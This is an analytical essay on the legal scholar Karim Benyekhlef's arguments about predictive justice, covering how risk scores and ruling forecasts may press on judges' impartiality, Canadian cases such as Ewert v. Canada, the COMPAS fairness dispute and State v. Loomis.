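# Karim Benyekhlef on predictive justice and the independence of judges

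## Benyekhlef's work and the meanings of predictive justice

Karim Benyekhlef is a Canadian legal scholar who studies how software affects courts. Benyekhlef teaches law at the Université de Montréal and directs its Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research centre that also builds tools for courts and for people with legal problems. Part of this work concerns predictive justice, the use of software to forecast a court's decision, help make it, or make it outright. The software's output might be a risk score (a number or category indicating, for example, how likely an accused person is to reoffend), a count of how other judges ruled in similar cases, or a proposed ruling. Benyekhlef worries about how such output affects the judge who receives it and the person whose case the judge decides.

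Benyekhlef joined the law faculty in 1989 and founded the Laboratory in 2010, according to the biography accompanying the lecture *Existe-t-il un juste usage et une réelle utilité de l'IA en justice ?* (2022). Benyekhlef has also held the university's LexUM research chair in legal information since October 2014. From 2018 to 2025, Benyekhlef directed a research partnership known by its French initials, AJC, which brought together more than 50 researchers and 42 partner organisations to use AI to help litigants and legal professionals. The Cyberjustice Laboratory (2026) lists Benyekhlef as holder of an international chair in AI and law at the Université Côte d'Azur in France for 2025-2027. It has also announced funding for a project, led by Benyekhlef, to find out whether a large language model can mediate complex disputes. The warnings discussed below therefore come from someone who builds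 this kind of technology and wants some of it to be used.

### The public record

Most of Benyekhlef's writing on the subject is in French, and much of it has a co-author. Two short pieces for a general audience appeared in early 2018. HuffPost published *L'intelligence artificielle nous interpelle tous* (Benyekhlef, 2018) on 18 January, and the magazine Policy Options published "L'IA et nos principes de justice fondamentale" (AI and our principles of fundamental justice) on 15 February. The second title borrows a phrase from section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, under which the state may take away a person's liberty only in accordance with those principles. The article was one of a run of Policy Options pieces on AI, and Librarianship.ca lists it alongside contributions on privacy, work and Indigenous knowledge.

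In the same year Benyekhlef wrote an article on predictive justice with Jie Zhu, whom the Cyberjustice Laboratory lists as a doctoral candidate and research assistant. The article focuses on low-intensity disputes, which are frequent, low-value civil conflicts such as consumer and tenancy claims. Benyekhlef and Zhu (2020) returned to the subject through online dispute resolution in *À l’intersection de l’ODR et de l’intelligence artificielle*. Benyekhlef's paper with Simon du Perron deals with algorithms more generally, including how hard it is for a person to prove that a risk tool discriminates.

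In an opinion piece that differed from most commentary of the time, Benyekhlef and Valentin Callipel, the Laboratory's head of mission, complained that the "chimère" of the robot judge stirs so much emotion that lawyers miss the real changes in how people resolve disputes (Benyekhlef and Callipel, 2020). In his May 2022 lecture, Benyekhlef again called the robot judge chimerical, as well as absurd, and proposed "augmented intelligence" as the better name for what software can offer in law.

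The fullest statement is *Rapport du Canada sur l'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice* (Benyekhlef and Lefebvre, 2022), which dates from a month before that lecture. It answers a questionnaire from the International Association of Penal Law, which was gathering national reports for its twenty-first congress. Gabriel Lefebvre was then a research officer at the Laboratory and a doctoral student at McGill University. The report has three parts, on predictive policing, predictive justice and the law of evidence. Because a criminal-law association set the questions, it deals mainly with bail, sentencing, prison and parole, and much less with the tenancy claims and consumer complaints that interest Benyekhlef elsewhere.

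There is less material in English. It includes an article with Lefebvre, "Predictive Policing in Canada", which appears in the Chaire LexUM's *Dans les médias*. In the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Perspective of Prof. Karim Benyekhlef* (2024), Benyekhlef objected to leaving the translation of Supreme Court judgments to automated tools alone, because the tools make mistakes and law is "an art of subtlety in words". Benyekhlef qualified the objection with "at this stage", so it concerns the tools of September 2024. There are also interviews, including a 2019 video about the AJC partnership on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's site, and conference appearances, such as the OECD's November 2025 round table on access to justice in Madrid, which the Laboratory announced.

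### Two senses of one term

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre distinguish two things that people call predictive justice. In one, a lawyer uses software to estimate how likely a court is to rule a certain way. A prosecutor or defence lawyer might do this before deciding how to proceed, and the judge need not see the result.

In the other sense, the software takes part in the decision. The authors describe a range of such uses. At one end is decision support, where a human judge receives the output, may reject it, and then decides. At the other is automated adjudication, where software settles the dispute without a human judge. Predictive justice in both senses can use the same software. Suppose a program estimates that courts release 80% of accused people in a certain situation. A defence lawyer can use that figure as a forecast, but it becomes decision support once somebody gives it to the judge.

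Risk scores fit this scheme a little awkwardly. A tool that estimates someone's chance of reoffending forecasts how a person will behave, not how a court will rule. The authors include such tools because they help judges and parole boards decide, and most of their Canadian examples are of this kind. The distinction matters because an argument about judges copying other judges applies most directly to software that has learned from past rulings.

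The authors are also wary of the word "predictive". In the part on policing, they treat it as a marketing term that promises too much, since the software only processes quantifiable facts and suggests places, times or people at risk. They still used "justice prédictive" because they kept the headings of the association's questionnaire.

They take their official definition from the federal government's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers any technology that informs or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. This broad definition includes systems that leave the final decision to a human. The techniques it lists range from neural networks to regression and systems of fixed rules, so software can qualify without using machine learning.

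The directive applies much more narrowly than its definition suggests. According to Benyekhlef and Lefebvre, the government wrote it for federal administrative bodies that provide a service to the public, not with criminal proceedings in mind. It excludes national security services and fraud detection. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre are unsure whether it applies to decisions of the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, and they doubt that it should. They find it hard to see a prisoner as a "client" receiving a "service", and they want additional safeguards for prisons.

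They also describe the directive as not obligatory, which seems to go too far. The directive is not a statute, but the departments within its scope have to follow it because it comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration. Their conclusion still holds for judges, because courts are not federal departments and the directive gives an accused person no protection at a bail hearing.

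### What the authors found in Canada in 2022

Canadian courts and prisons used prediction widely by 2022, but with hardly any AI. Their predictions came from actuarial tools, which estimate a person's risk from how people with similar traits behaved in the past. An assessor typically goes through a list of factors, such as previous convictions, and adds up a score.

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre name many of these instruments. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment estimates the risk of repeated violence against a partner, and Ontario tried it at the bail stage in a pilot announced in 2004. Courts sometimes see the Static-99R, a scale for sexual offenders, at sentencing. The Security Reclassification Scale helps the prison service decide how closely to confine someone. The Ontario revision of the Level of Service Inventory assesses prisoners' risks and needs. Several other instruments came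 before the Supreme Court in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a prisoner's challenge to their use on Indigenous people.

The authors wrote that there seemed to be no notable use of AI in Canada to inform or assist criminal or correctional decisions. They based this cautious finding on a 2020 study of algorithmic policing by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. A survey could easily have missed some uses, because Canada had no public register of such systems and, according to a remark the authors quote, case workers and probation officers do not always declare that they have used a risk report. The finding applied only to criminal law. The authors thought automated or assisted decisions were already common in public administration, with some use in immigration and asylum cases. In the United States, courts were already using algorithmic risk tools such as COMPAS for bail and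 sentencing.

What Canada did have was projects, and three of them stand out.

In 2018, Albert Yoon, Benjamin Alarie and Anthony Niblett were doing academic research in British Columbia on whether a machine-learning system could assist bail decisions. The three had also created Blue J Legal, a company whose software looks for "hidden patterns" in employment-law rulings to predict how courts will decide. That product is predictive justice in the lawyer's sense, which Benyekhlef and Lefebvre describe as neither common nor well documented in Canada. Their description may hold for prosecutors and defence lawyers, but employment lawyers could evidently buy such software.

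SmartBail, an Ontario tool intended for judges, used machine learning to assess risk before trial. A lawyer and an engineer developed it with the Legal Innovation Zone at what was then Ryerson University and with a private business accelerator. Its web address later passed to a shoe shop. Its makers had promised decisions that were faster, fairer and much cheaper for taxpayers.

Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan were working on a machine-learning alternative to the Level of Service Inventory for use in prisons. Their methods included a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the separate statistical weight of each answer into one probability. The authors date the work from 2020, though they also cite a 2016 master's thesis from the same university on the same idea. They say that if prison authorities had adopted the tool, it would have been the first algorithmic tool in Canadian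 corrections to assist decisions that directly affect a person's liberty.

Governments showed some interest but little urgency. A spokesperson for Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General confirmed in 2018 that the province was in the early stages of looking at an algorithmic tool for bail. A year later, the ministry would say only that it was "investigating modern methods of case evaluation, such as risk assessment tools".

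Benyekhlef and Lefebvre nevertheless expected AI tools to arrive. They see criminal justice moving from punishing past acts towards preventing future ones. The older actuarial scores made it normal to ask how dangerous a person is at each stage of a case, and AI would only intensify that habit. People also defend both kinds of tool by arguing that they make decisions more objective and uniform. This plausibly explains why resistance might be low, but it is weaker as a forecast, since one of the three projects had already lost its web address to another business.

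By late 2026 the rules had changed more visibly than the tools of the 2022 survey. The Law Commission of Ontario (CDO in French) had taken up AI in criminal justice with a set of papers that includes the CDO's *Sommaire et liste des questions de consultation* (2025). On 4 September 2026 Quebec's four chief justices issued guidelines with the declaration that judging is an exclusively human act. Then on 20 October the Canadian Judicial Council, the body of senior judges that oversees federally appointed judges, replaced its 2024 guidelines on AI. As Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, reports, the Council now sorts judges' uses of AI into three classes:

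| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Administrative and drafting help; chronologies of uncontested facts; summaries that the judge then checks |
| Limited, with independent verification | Spotting inconsistencies in evidence; identifying ranges of sentences or damages; translating draft reasons |
| Prohibited | Settling questions of law or fact; assessing credibility; exercising discretion; deciding guilt or sentence |

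These judges therefore cannot use automated adjudication, but they can still use a good deal of decision support. The middle row is the most relevant here, because software that gives a judge the usual range of sentences for an offence is very close to what Benyekhlef and Lefebvre had in mind in 2022. The Council allows such software as long as the judge verifies the result independently. Vernier adds that individual judges generally need not disclose that they have used AI. The Council does ask courts to be transparent about the systems they deploy.

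The Council's guidelines also do not cover most bail hearings, where the 2022 projects would have applied. They address federally appointed judges, whereas provincially appointed judges and justices of the peace conduct most of these hearings in Canada.

### Independence and impartiality in Canadian law

Section 11(d) of the Charter gives anyone charged with an offence the right to a fair and public hearing "by an independent and impartial tribunal". The Supreme Court of Canada distinguished independence from impartiality in *Valente v. The Queen* (1985), a challenge to the independence of Ontario's provincial court judges.

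Impartiality is a judge's state of mind, an openness towards the parties and the issues in a particular case. Independence concerns the judge's position in relation to others, above all the government, and it depends on objective guarantees as well as on the judge's own attitude. A fair-minded judge whom a minister could dismiss at will would be impartial but not independent.

The Court named three guarantees of judicial independence. Security of tenure means that nobody can remove a judge except for cause, and only after an independent review in which the judge can respond. Financial security means that the law establishes the right to a salary and pension, and the government cannot interfere with that right arbitrarily. Institutional independence means that the court controls the administrative matters that bear directly on judging, such as which judge hears which case and when the court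 sits. The test is whether a reasonable person would see the tribunal as independent, and Ontario's provincial judges met it.

Section 11(d) covers only people charged with an offence. A tenant in a rent dispute in Quebec can instead rely on section 23 of the province's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, whose guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal also covers civil matters.

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre argue, under the heading "Impartialité et déresponsabilisation" (impartiality and the loss of responsibility), that a prediction puts pressure on a judge, and they invoke the impartiality that section 11(d) protects. This makes sense on the *Valente* definitions. Software does not take away a judge's post or salary, but Benyekhlef and Lefebvre fear that it could leave the judge unable to approach the case with an open mind.

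Yet the pressure they describe comes from other judges, through a tool that reports their decisions, and Canadian law also treats pressure from other judges as a matter of independence. In *Beauregard v. Canada* (1986) the Supreme Court held that no outsider should interfere with a judge's decision, "be it government, pressure group, individual or even another judge". It is doubtful that a statistic can interfere in this sense, since the judges whose decisions it summarizes were only deciding their own cases. The claim of interference would be stronger if a government chose the tool and expected judges to follow it. Ontario's interest in a bail algorithm came from the Ministry of the Attorney General, which is also responsible for the province's prosecutors.

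## How a prediction can press on a judge

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre describe a judge who must decide a case alone and has a proposal from a program that has compiled past rulings. The judge learns from the program that many colleagues decided similar cases a certain way and would probably decide this one the same way. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre think a single judge would find it hard to go against that.

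Presenting the prediction as a number adds to the pressure on a judge. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre quote the sociologist Angèle Christin, who has studied risk scores in American courts, on how a figure from a computer always seems more scientific than other information, including one's feelings about an offender. A judge without training in statistics may think the prediction is wrong for this defendant but feel unable to challenge the formula or to write convincing reasons for departing from the prediction, and agreeing with it is much less work.

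If enough judges follow the prediction, their rulings converge. The report calls this an "effet moutonnier", or herd effect, and takes the idea from *Justice digitale*, a book by the French magistrate Antoine Garapon and the philosopher Jean Lassègue that it relies on for much of its argument here. Judges also still sign their rulings but come to regard the tool as responsible for the outcome. Benyekhlef had already written with du Perron that the recommendation takes the place of the human decision. The law also stops developing, because the tool has learned one conception of a just outcome from past rulings and judges no longer depart from it in ways that might change it.

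Benyekhlef and Lefebvre overstate this last step when they write that the tools will permit no evolution and no departure at all. They themselves describe tools that put pressure on judges. Some judges will resist that pressure, and decision support doesn't forbid them from doing so.

They call the whole process the "éclipse du jugement" (eclipse of judgment), a phrase they take from Benyekhlef's 2018 article with Zhu. Their footnote also cites Garapon and Lassègue, so the phrase may have started there. According to the sentence they quote from the article, the eclipse encroaches on our autonomy in deliberating and can happen only because the tools have masses of data to draw on. The article's full title, listed in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Publications Karim Benyekhlef*, pairs big data with low-intensity disputes. The pairing makes sense because a court that hears thousands of similar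 rent claims has plenty of rulings to compile, whereas an unusual homicide has few close matches. The herd effect should therefore be a bigger danger in the tenancy and consumer cases of the 2018 article than in much of the criminal law that the 2022 report covers.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one common type of rent dispute 80% of judges rule for the tenant and 20% for the landlord. A company trains a tool on these rulings, and the courts adopt it. Half of the judges who would have ruled for the landlord see the 80% figure and follow the majority, so dissent falls from 20% to 10%. The company then trains a new version on only the latest rulings. Judges now see a 90% majority, half of the remaining dissenters follow it, and dissent falls to 5%.

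The second halving, from 10% to 5%, depends on one of two assumptions. Either the judges who gave way to the tool have come to share the majority's view, or a 90% majority influences judges more than an 80% one, so that three-quarters of the would-be dissenters give way instead of half. Otherwise, 20% of judges would still want to rule for the landlord when the new version arrived, half of them would follow the tool as before, and dissent would stay at 10%.

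The example also assumes that every judge sees the figure, that the cases stay alike and that nobody reacts by going against the majority. Keeping the older rulings in the data would slow the growth of the majority that judges see. If each period had the same number of cases, the second version would show 85%, not 90%. An appeal court could break the loop with one ruling for the landlord, which would bind the judges below it regardless of how many earlier rulings went the other way. A tool that only counted rulings would still show the old majority until there were enough new rulings to change it.

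Convergence might even be an improvement. If the 20% had misread the statute, landlords were winning or losing depending on which judge they drew, and the tool would have corrected that. Convergence is a problem only if some of the dissenters had noticed something the majority had missed.

The example also doesn't fit the actuarial tools that dominate the 2022 report, since a risk score doesn't show a judge how colleagues ruled.

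### Correlation and legal reasoning

The worry about pressure rests on the claim that software for forecasting rulings only finds correlations. It finds that certain features tend to go with certain outcomes across many cases, but it doesn't follow that those features justify the outcome in law. A judge hears both sides, decides which facts the evidence proves and what they mean, picks out the precedents that resemble the case in legally relevant ways, and explains why the others don't apply. One decision from a higher court can outweigh a hundred from lower courts, even though a simple count treats them all equally.

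Garapon and Lassègue make this point philosophically, and Benyekhlef and Lefebvre adopt their argument. They see a prediction as a pure mathematical correlation with no basis in people's lived experience of dealing with one another. Law, they argue, needs an element that nobody can calculate in advance, because it allows a judge to adapt or change a rule. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre add, following the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, that a trial turns a conflict into an exchange of words, which helps to form the just decision. Software that computes a result from other people's cases does not draw on that exchange.

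This describes judges at their best. Research on how they actually decide, much of it reviewed in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), is less flattering. In a 1975 study, judges setting bail claimed to weigh the charges, the criminal record, employment and local ties, but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. A later experiment on bail found that a rule using only two factors best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided. American federal courts name up to thirteen factors when they decide whether a trademark confuses consumers, but appear to use two. Judges can evidently write legal reasons for decisions that they reached through something quite close to a correlation.

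Benyekhlef and Lefebvre also write that delegating to a machine only compiles and multiplies the fallibility of all the earlier judges. But their review includes a 2018 result from Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model only imitated judges' bail decisions and did better than the judges at reducing crime. This is probably because individual judges respond to tiredness, demeanour and other irrelevant cues, and a model of many decisions averages some of this out. Averaging would not remove an error that most judges share. Bail was also a favourable case, because the law there told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, whereas a sentence has to reflect much else.

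The 2022 report raises surprisingly little objection to this kind of inconsistency, though defendants who are treated more harshly because of it might object. It quotes with approval a senior American judge, interviewed by Christin, who said that the same defendant before the same judge could get a completely different decision two weeks later, and that this is justice.

### Would ignorance make judges freer?

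Bruno Pireyre, a senior judge at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, had already answered the fear of conformity in November 2017, at a conference of French-speaking judicial councils. He said some people would see a mental constraint that pushes judges to decide as most others do, but he thought this underrated judges, who learn independence from the start of their careers. He asked how anyone could seriously believe that judges become freer by staying relatively ignorant of what their counterparts decide in similar cases. The passage appears in *Le service public de la justice face à la justice prédictive* (2020), a blog post by Predictice, which sells this kind of software and has an obvious interest in the answer.

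Pireyre is right that ignorance is a poor protection. But the conference was about putting judgments online, and reading judgments differs from receiving a percentage. A judge who reads twenty rulings learns the reasons for them and may find that the two dissenting ones are the most careful, which a judge who sees only "80%" can't discover. Pireyre's reply therefore works well for a tool that leads the judge to the rulings, but less well for one that supplies only a number.

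Predictice expects that systematic use of such tools will eventually make rulings more uniform, and regards this mostly as a benefit. The company says judges who want to diverge need only explain themselves clearly, but Benyekhlef and Lefebvre fear that a judge will feel unequipped to do so.

Canadian judges already work under pressure of this sort, and much of it is lawful. Precedents from higher courts bind them. Under the Criminal Code, they should give similar sentences to similar offenders for similar offences committed in similar circumstances, and appeal courts set out sentencing ranges. But the law also determines how much weight these carry. In *R. v. Lacasse* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada held that sentencing ranges are guidelines and that a sentence outside the range is not wrong for that reason alone. No comparable rule determines how much weight a judge should give to the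 fact that 80% of colleagues decided the other way. Most of those colleagues may sit at the same level as the judge, where their rulings aren't binding. The lack of such a rule seems a better basis for the worry than peer influence as such.

### The French court experiment

Two French courts of appeal tested a commercial program of this kind for about three months in 2017. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, studied the test at one of the courts. The program, which they call by the pseudonym PréviCompute, searched and charted appeal court rulings. Its makers had first built it to calculate sums such as compensation for dismissal. The test covered only civil cases, and the judges were volunteers. Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed the developer twice and four of the judges, half of those taking part and probably the more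 enthusiastic half. They did not compare rulings from before and after the test.

All four judges had tried the program now and then and lost interest. They complained that it returned too many irrelevant results, or that they couldn't search by the criteria they wanted. Many participants also had computer systems so old that they saw only a degraded version of the interface. A year later, G’sell (2018) predicted in *L’automatisation des décisions de justice, jusqu’où ?* that judges, although sovereign, would not be able to ignore such forecasts. These judges had easily ignored the program, but the trial is weak evidence against the herd effect because a program that hardly anyone used can't show what a good one would do.

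One episode supports Benyekhlef and Lefebvre. The developer recalled that several judges, when shown the program, looked up their own decisions without being asked and checked whether they were near the average. One nudged a colleague and said she had told him he was below average. All the judges Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed brought up this practice and said it made them answerable for their decisions to one another and to outsiders such as lawyers.

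The judges had also been using their own aids for years, including templates for routine judgments and a spreadsheet that gave compensation for unfair dismissal by age and length of service. A national reference document suggested sums for bodily injury. When judges discussed sharing that document with lawyers, around 2008 to 2010, some court presidents objected that doing so would bind judges to it and expose them to blame for not applying it. The document involved no AI, but people now raise the same objection to algorithms.

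One interviewee thought that lower-court judges, who hear many kinds of dispute, might find the figures harder to resist than specialised appeal judges would. This suggests that a judge's confidence in the subject matters at least as much as training in statistics, which the 2022 report emphasises.

Prediction could also change which cases reach a judge. If both sides can foresee the result of a standard claim, they may settle it, leaving courts with rarer disputes where the statistics are thin and judges have more freedom. Licoppe and Dumoulin are wary of this argument, noting that people said the same about faster criminal procedures in France, which ended up putting more pressure on magistrates to process cases quickly and punish more.

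### How judges respond to scores and recommendations

American courts have used risk tools for much longer, and many judges there pay them little attention. Licoppe and Dumoulin report that people in the courts Christin studied did not always use programs such as COMPAS where they had them, and when they did, the score did not necessarily affect the decision. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite Christin on "foot-dragging" by judges who put the statistics aside and trust their experience, but they don't explain how this fits with their own account of a judge who can hardly say no to a prediction. They also note that discretion can move to people the public sees less, such as police and probation officers. A judge who ignores a score may still read a file that a probation officer prepared with the score in mind.

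The more recent measurements mostly agree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a real court, which had a sample of 1,891 and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, though they would surely have made many of the same decisions anyway. Their rates of wrongly predicting that someone would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

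Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. This is evidence, at least for risk scores, against a loop like the one in the invented example, where the pressure builds with each version. They also found that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the recommendation, so a judge can resist a tool without judging with an open mind. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Others did worse, partly because they were too ready to jail people with an address in another state.

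None of these studies directly tests the herd effect. The randomised trial measured errors, so its null result doesn't show whether judges' rulings became more alike. Because the tools studied give risk scores, the results mainly concern the influence of a number that looks scientific, which seems to sway judges less than Benyekhlef and Lefebvre feared. They provide almost no evidence about the pressure of peers.

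Experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number a person has already seen, give some reason for caution in the other direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several studies that found it in jurors and professional judges. A suggested sentence in months or an award in dollars may well influence a judge more than a label of high or low risk, because the judge has to produce a number of the same kind.

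### Language models that write reasons

The 2022 report came out some months before ChatGPT, and its argument about correlation is about scores and forecasts. A language model also works from statistical patterns, but its output can include a discussion of the parties' submissions, a comparison of precedents and reasons why one of them applies. A judge can spot a misread statute in a draft without knowing any statistics. The objections that judges lack the means to challenge a machine's output and that the output is only a number are therefore much weaker for language models.

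One fair objection is that the written reasons may not be what produced the result. Licoppe and Dumoulin describe legal theorists who hold the same view of human judgments, seeing the reasons as a justification meant to convince readers, not a record of how the judge reached the decision. In both cases, a reader can still check whether the reasons are good.

The pressure to agree could nevertheless grow. A judge who accepts a bare forecast still has to write the judgment, and may discover while writing it that the forecast was wrong, but a judge who is given a finished draft loses that chance. If many judges consult the same model, their rulings could also converge without anyone seeing a count of colleagues' decisions, producing a herd effect without peer pressure. We don't know how strong these effects are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave document-generating tools out of their review, and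 the modest effects of risk scores may not carry over to such tools. The question is narrower for federally appointed judges in Canada, because the Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidelines forbid them to let AI decide points of law or fact.

### Colleagues, vendors and governments

Benyekhlef and Lefebvre describe a pressure on the judge's impartiality that comes from colleagues and is strengthened by the machine's apparent objectivity. They are scathing about the commercial promises behind these tools, but in that passage they do not discuss how a vendor might affect a judge's independence.

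A vendor can influence a court by choosing which rulings go into the data and which cases count as similar, and by selling lawyers an analysis of how a named judge tends to rule. The French judges had controlled their own scales and could argue about whether to share them, but they had no such choice with private software aimed at lawyers and companies. Eltis (2024), in *Déléguer l’autorité au système ?*, is concerned about a broader dependence, in which courts short of resources enter unregulated partnerships with multinational companies that make their money from data. Such partnerships could reduce a court's independence even if none of its judges ever looked at a prediction.

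Benyekhlef and Lefebvre also leave out of their discussion of impartiality any pressure from a government that wants judges to follow its chosen tool. French judges seem alert to such pressure. One, whose templates a few colleagues used, told Licoppe and Dumoulin about the indignation when the Ministry of Justice issued a similar directive, even over something as small as which word to use for a car. Judges who react like that to a ministry might be much less guarded about an average of their colleagues' rulings.

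## Opacity, bias and the right to contest a score

To contest a risk score, a defendant first has to find out how the tool produced it. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre believe that Canadian law makes this too hard and that both equality and fair procedure suffer. They take part of the argument from *Les algorithmes et l'État de droit*, a working paper du Perron and Benyekhlef published in June 2021.

### Design choices and the burden of proof

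The people who build a tool decide which data it uses, which facts about a person count and how heavily, and which mistakes they can tolerate. If they set it to miss fewer future offenders, it will flag more people who would never have reoffended. The software only produces a number, so someone also has to decide where "high risk" starts. The Law Commission of Ontario, quoted by Benyekhlef and Lefebvre, considers turning the number into a category a value judgment, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi agree.

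Reasonable people disagree about such choices. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan collected 21 definitions of fairness that a designer could use. Once a designer writes one of them into the code, the judge and the defendant see only the score, and the company may treat the rest as a trade secret. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre fear that the designer's idea of fairness then replaces the judge's without anyone having argued for it in court.

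Section 15 of the Charter forbids the state to discriminate, but people who say that a tool discriminates against them must prove it. Du Perron and Benyekhlef call this burden a major obstacle to equality. The evidence may be in code and data that somebody else controls, so Benyekhlef and Lefebvre conclude that the right to equality depends on transparency, including access to the source code.

They also blame a lack of technical training among people in the courtroom, as well as machine learning, which they say can change a program until even its programmer no longer understands it. This last problem is rare among risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. COMPAS seems to be close to a simple weighted sum, which a lawyer could probably follow if the company published the weights.

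### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons when the Supreme Court of Canada decided his case in 2018. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service used. Four estimated the risk of reoffending: the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which also assesses psychopathy; two guides to the risk of violent reoffending, one of them designed for sexual offenders; and the Static-99, which covers sexual or violent reoffending. The fifth was a scale that helped staff plan treatment for sexual offenders. None of them used AI. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

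He won under section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, the statute that governs federal prisons. It requires the Service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate, up to date and complete. The majority held that this duty covered the results of risk tools, so the Service had to care whether a tool predicted well. Two dissenting judges read it as a duty to keep good records. The majority found that the Service had breached the duty because it had known about doubts over the tools for years and kept using them without doing the research to settle those doubts. The Court declared the breach but did not ban the tools or undo past decisions. It said the Service might have to stop using the tools, depending on what the research found.

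Ewert's Charter claims failed. Under section 7, he had not shown that using the tools had no rational connection to public safety. Under section 15, he had too little evidence that the tools overestimated the risk Indigenous prisoners posed or led to harsher conditions for them.

*Ewert* supports Benyekhlef and Lefebvre on the burden of proof, but it fits their argument about secrecy less well. Researchers had published a good deal about these tools. Ewert lacked a study comparing the tools' predictions with what Indigenous prisoners later did, and source code would not have given him one. The accuracy duty in section 24(1) helped him because it made the Correctional Service responsible for the research. But the duty binds only the Service, so it does not help someone whose score a prosecutor presents at a bail hearing.

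Benyekhlef and Lefebvre cite studies with mixed results. One found that a tool from the Level of Service family predicted reliably for Indigenous offenders, but urged caution because of differences in the results. Another suggested that fixed factors such as a criminal record exaggerate these offenders' risk. By 2021 the Parole Board's policy manual limited members' use of actuarial tools to groups on which researchers had validated them.

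### COMPAS and two kinds of equality

The best-known evidence of bias comes from the United States. In "Machine Bias" (2016), the news organisation ProPublica looked at more than 7,000 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
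|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concentrated on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the last row was the right test. It argued that the tool was fair because a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

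Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags two-thirds of those who reoffend, and two-thirds of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

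The flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who would not have reoffended are three and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The designer could lower that rate to 14% in group A and keep the flag as reliable by flagging only about 17 people there. But then the tool would catch about 11 of that group's 60 reoffenders, compared with 20 of 30 in group B.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then:

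false-positive rate = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *v* and *s* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides.

Those percentages call for some caution because they are based on new charges, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. Matias Barenstein also found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% but hardly changed the false-positive rates.

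Benyekhlef and Lefebvre report the view, citing Citizen Lab and the du Perron paper, that evidence like ProPublica's could support a discrimination claim in Canada. Northpointe's figures complicate that argument, because the issue in *Ewert* was whether a tool overestimates a group's risk, and the figures suggest that COMPAS did not do so for Black defendants. A claimant would probably do better to argue that the tool wrongly flags members of one group as high risk disproportionately often, whether or not it overestimates that group's risk on average.

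Newer research is less about COMPAS and more about how well such tools work in general. A common measure is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so guessing would score 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with results from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Very few studies check whether people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend about 10% of the time, which is close to what Ewert needed to know.

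Leaving out sensitive traits does not solve the problem. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that uses age can give them higher scores without using race. A tool that leaves out gender may overestimate the risk that women pose.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

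In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the formula was a trade secret, and that COMPAS assessed him as a member of a group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, even though neither he nor the court knew how COMPAS weighted them.

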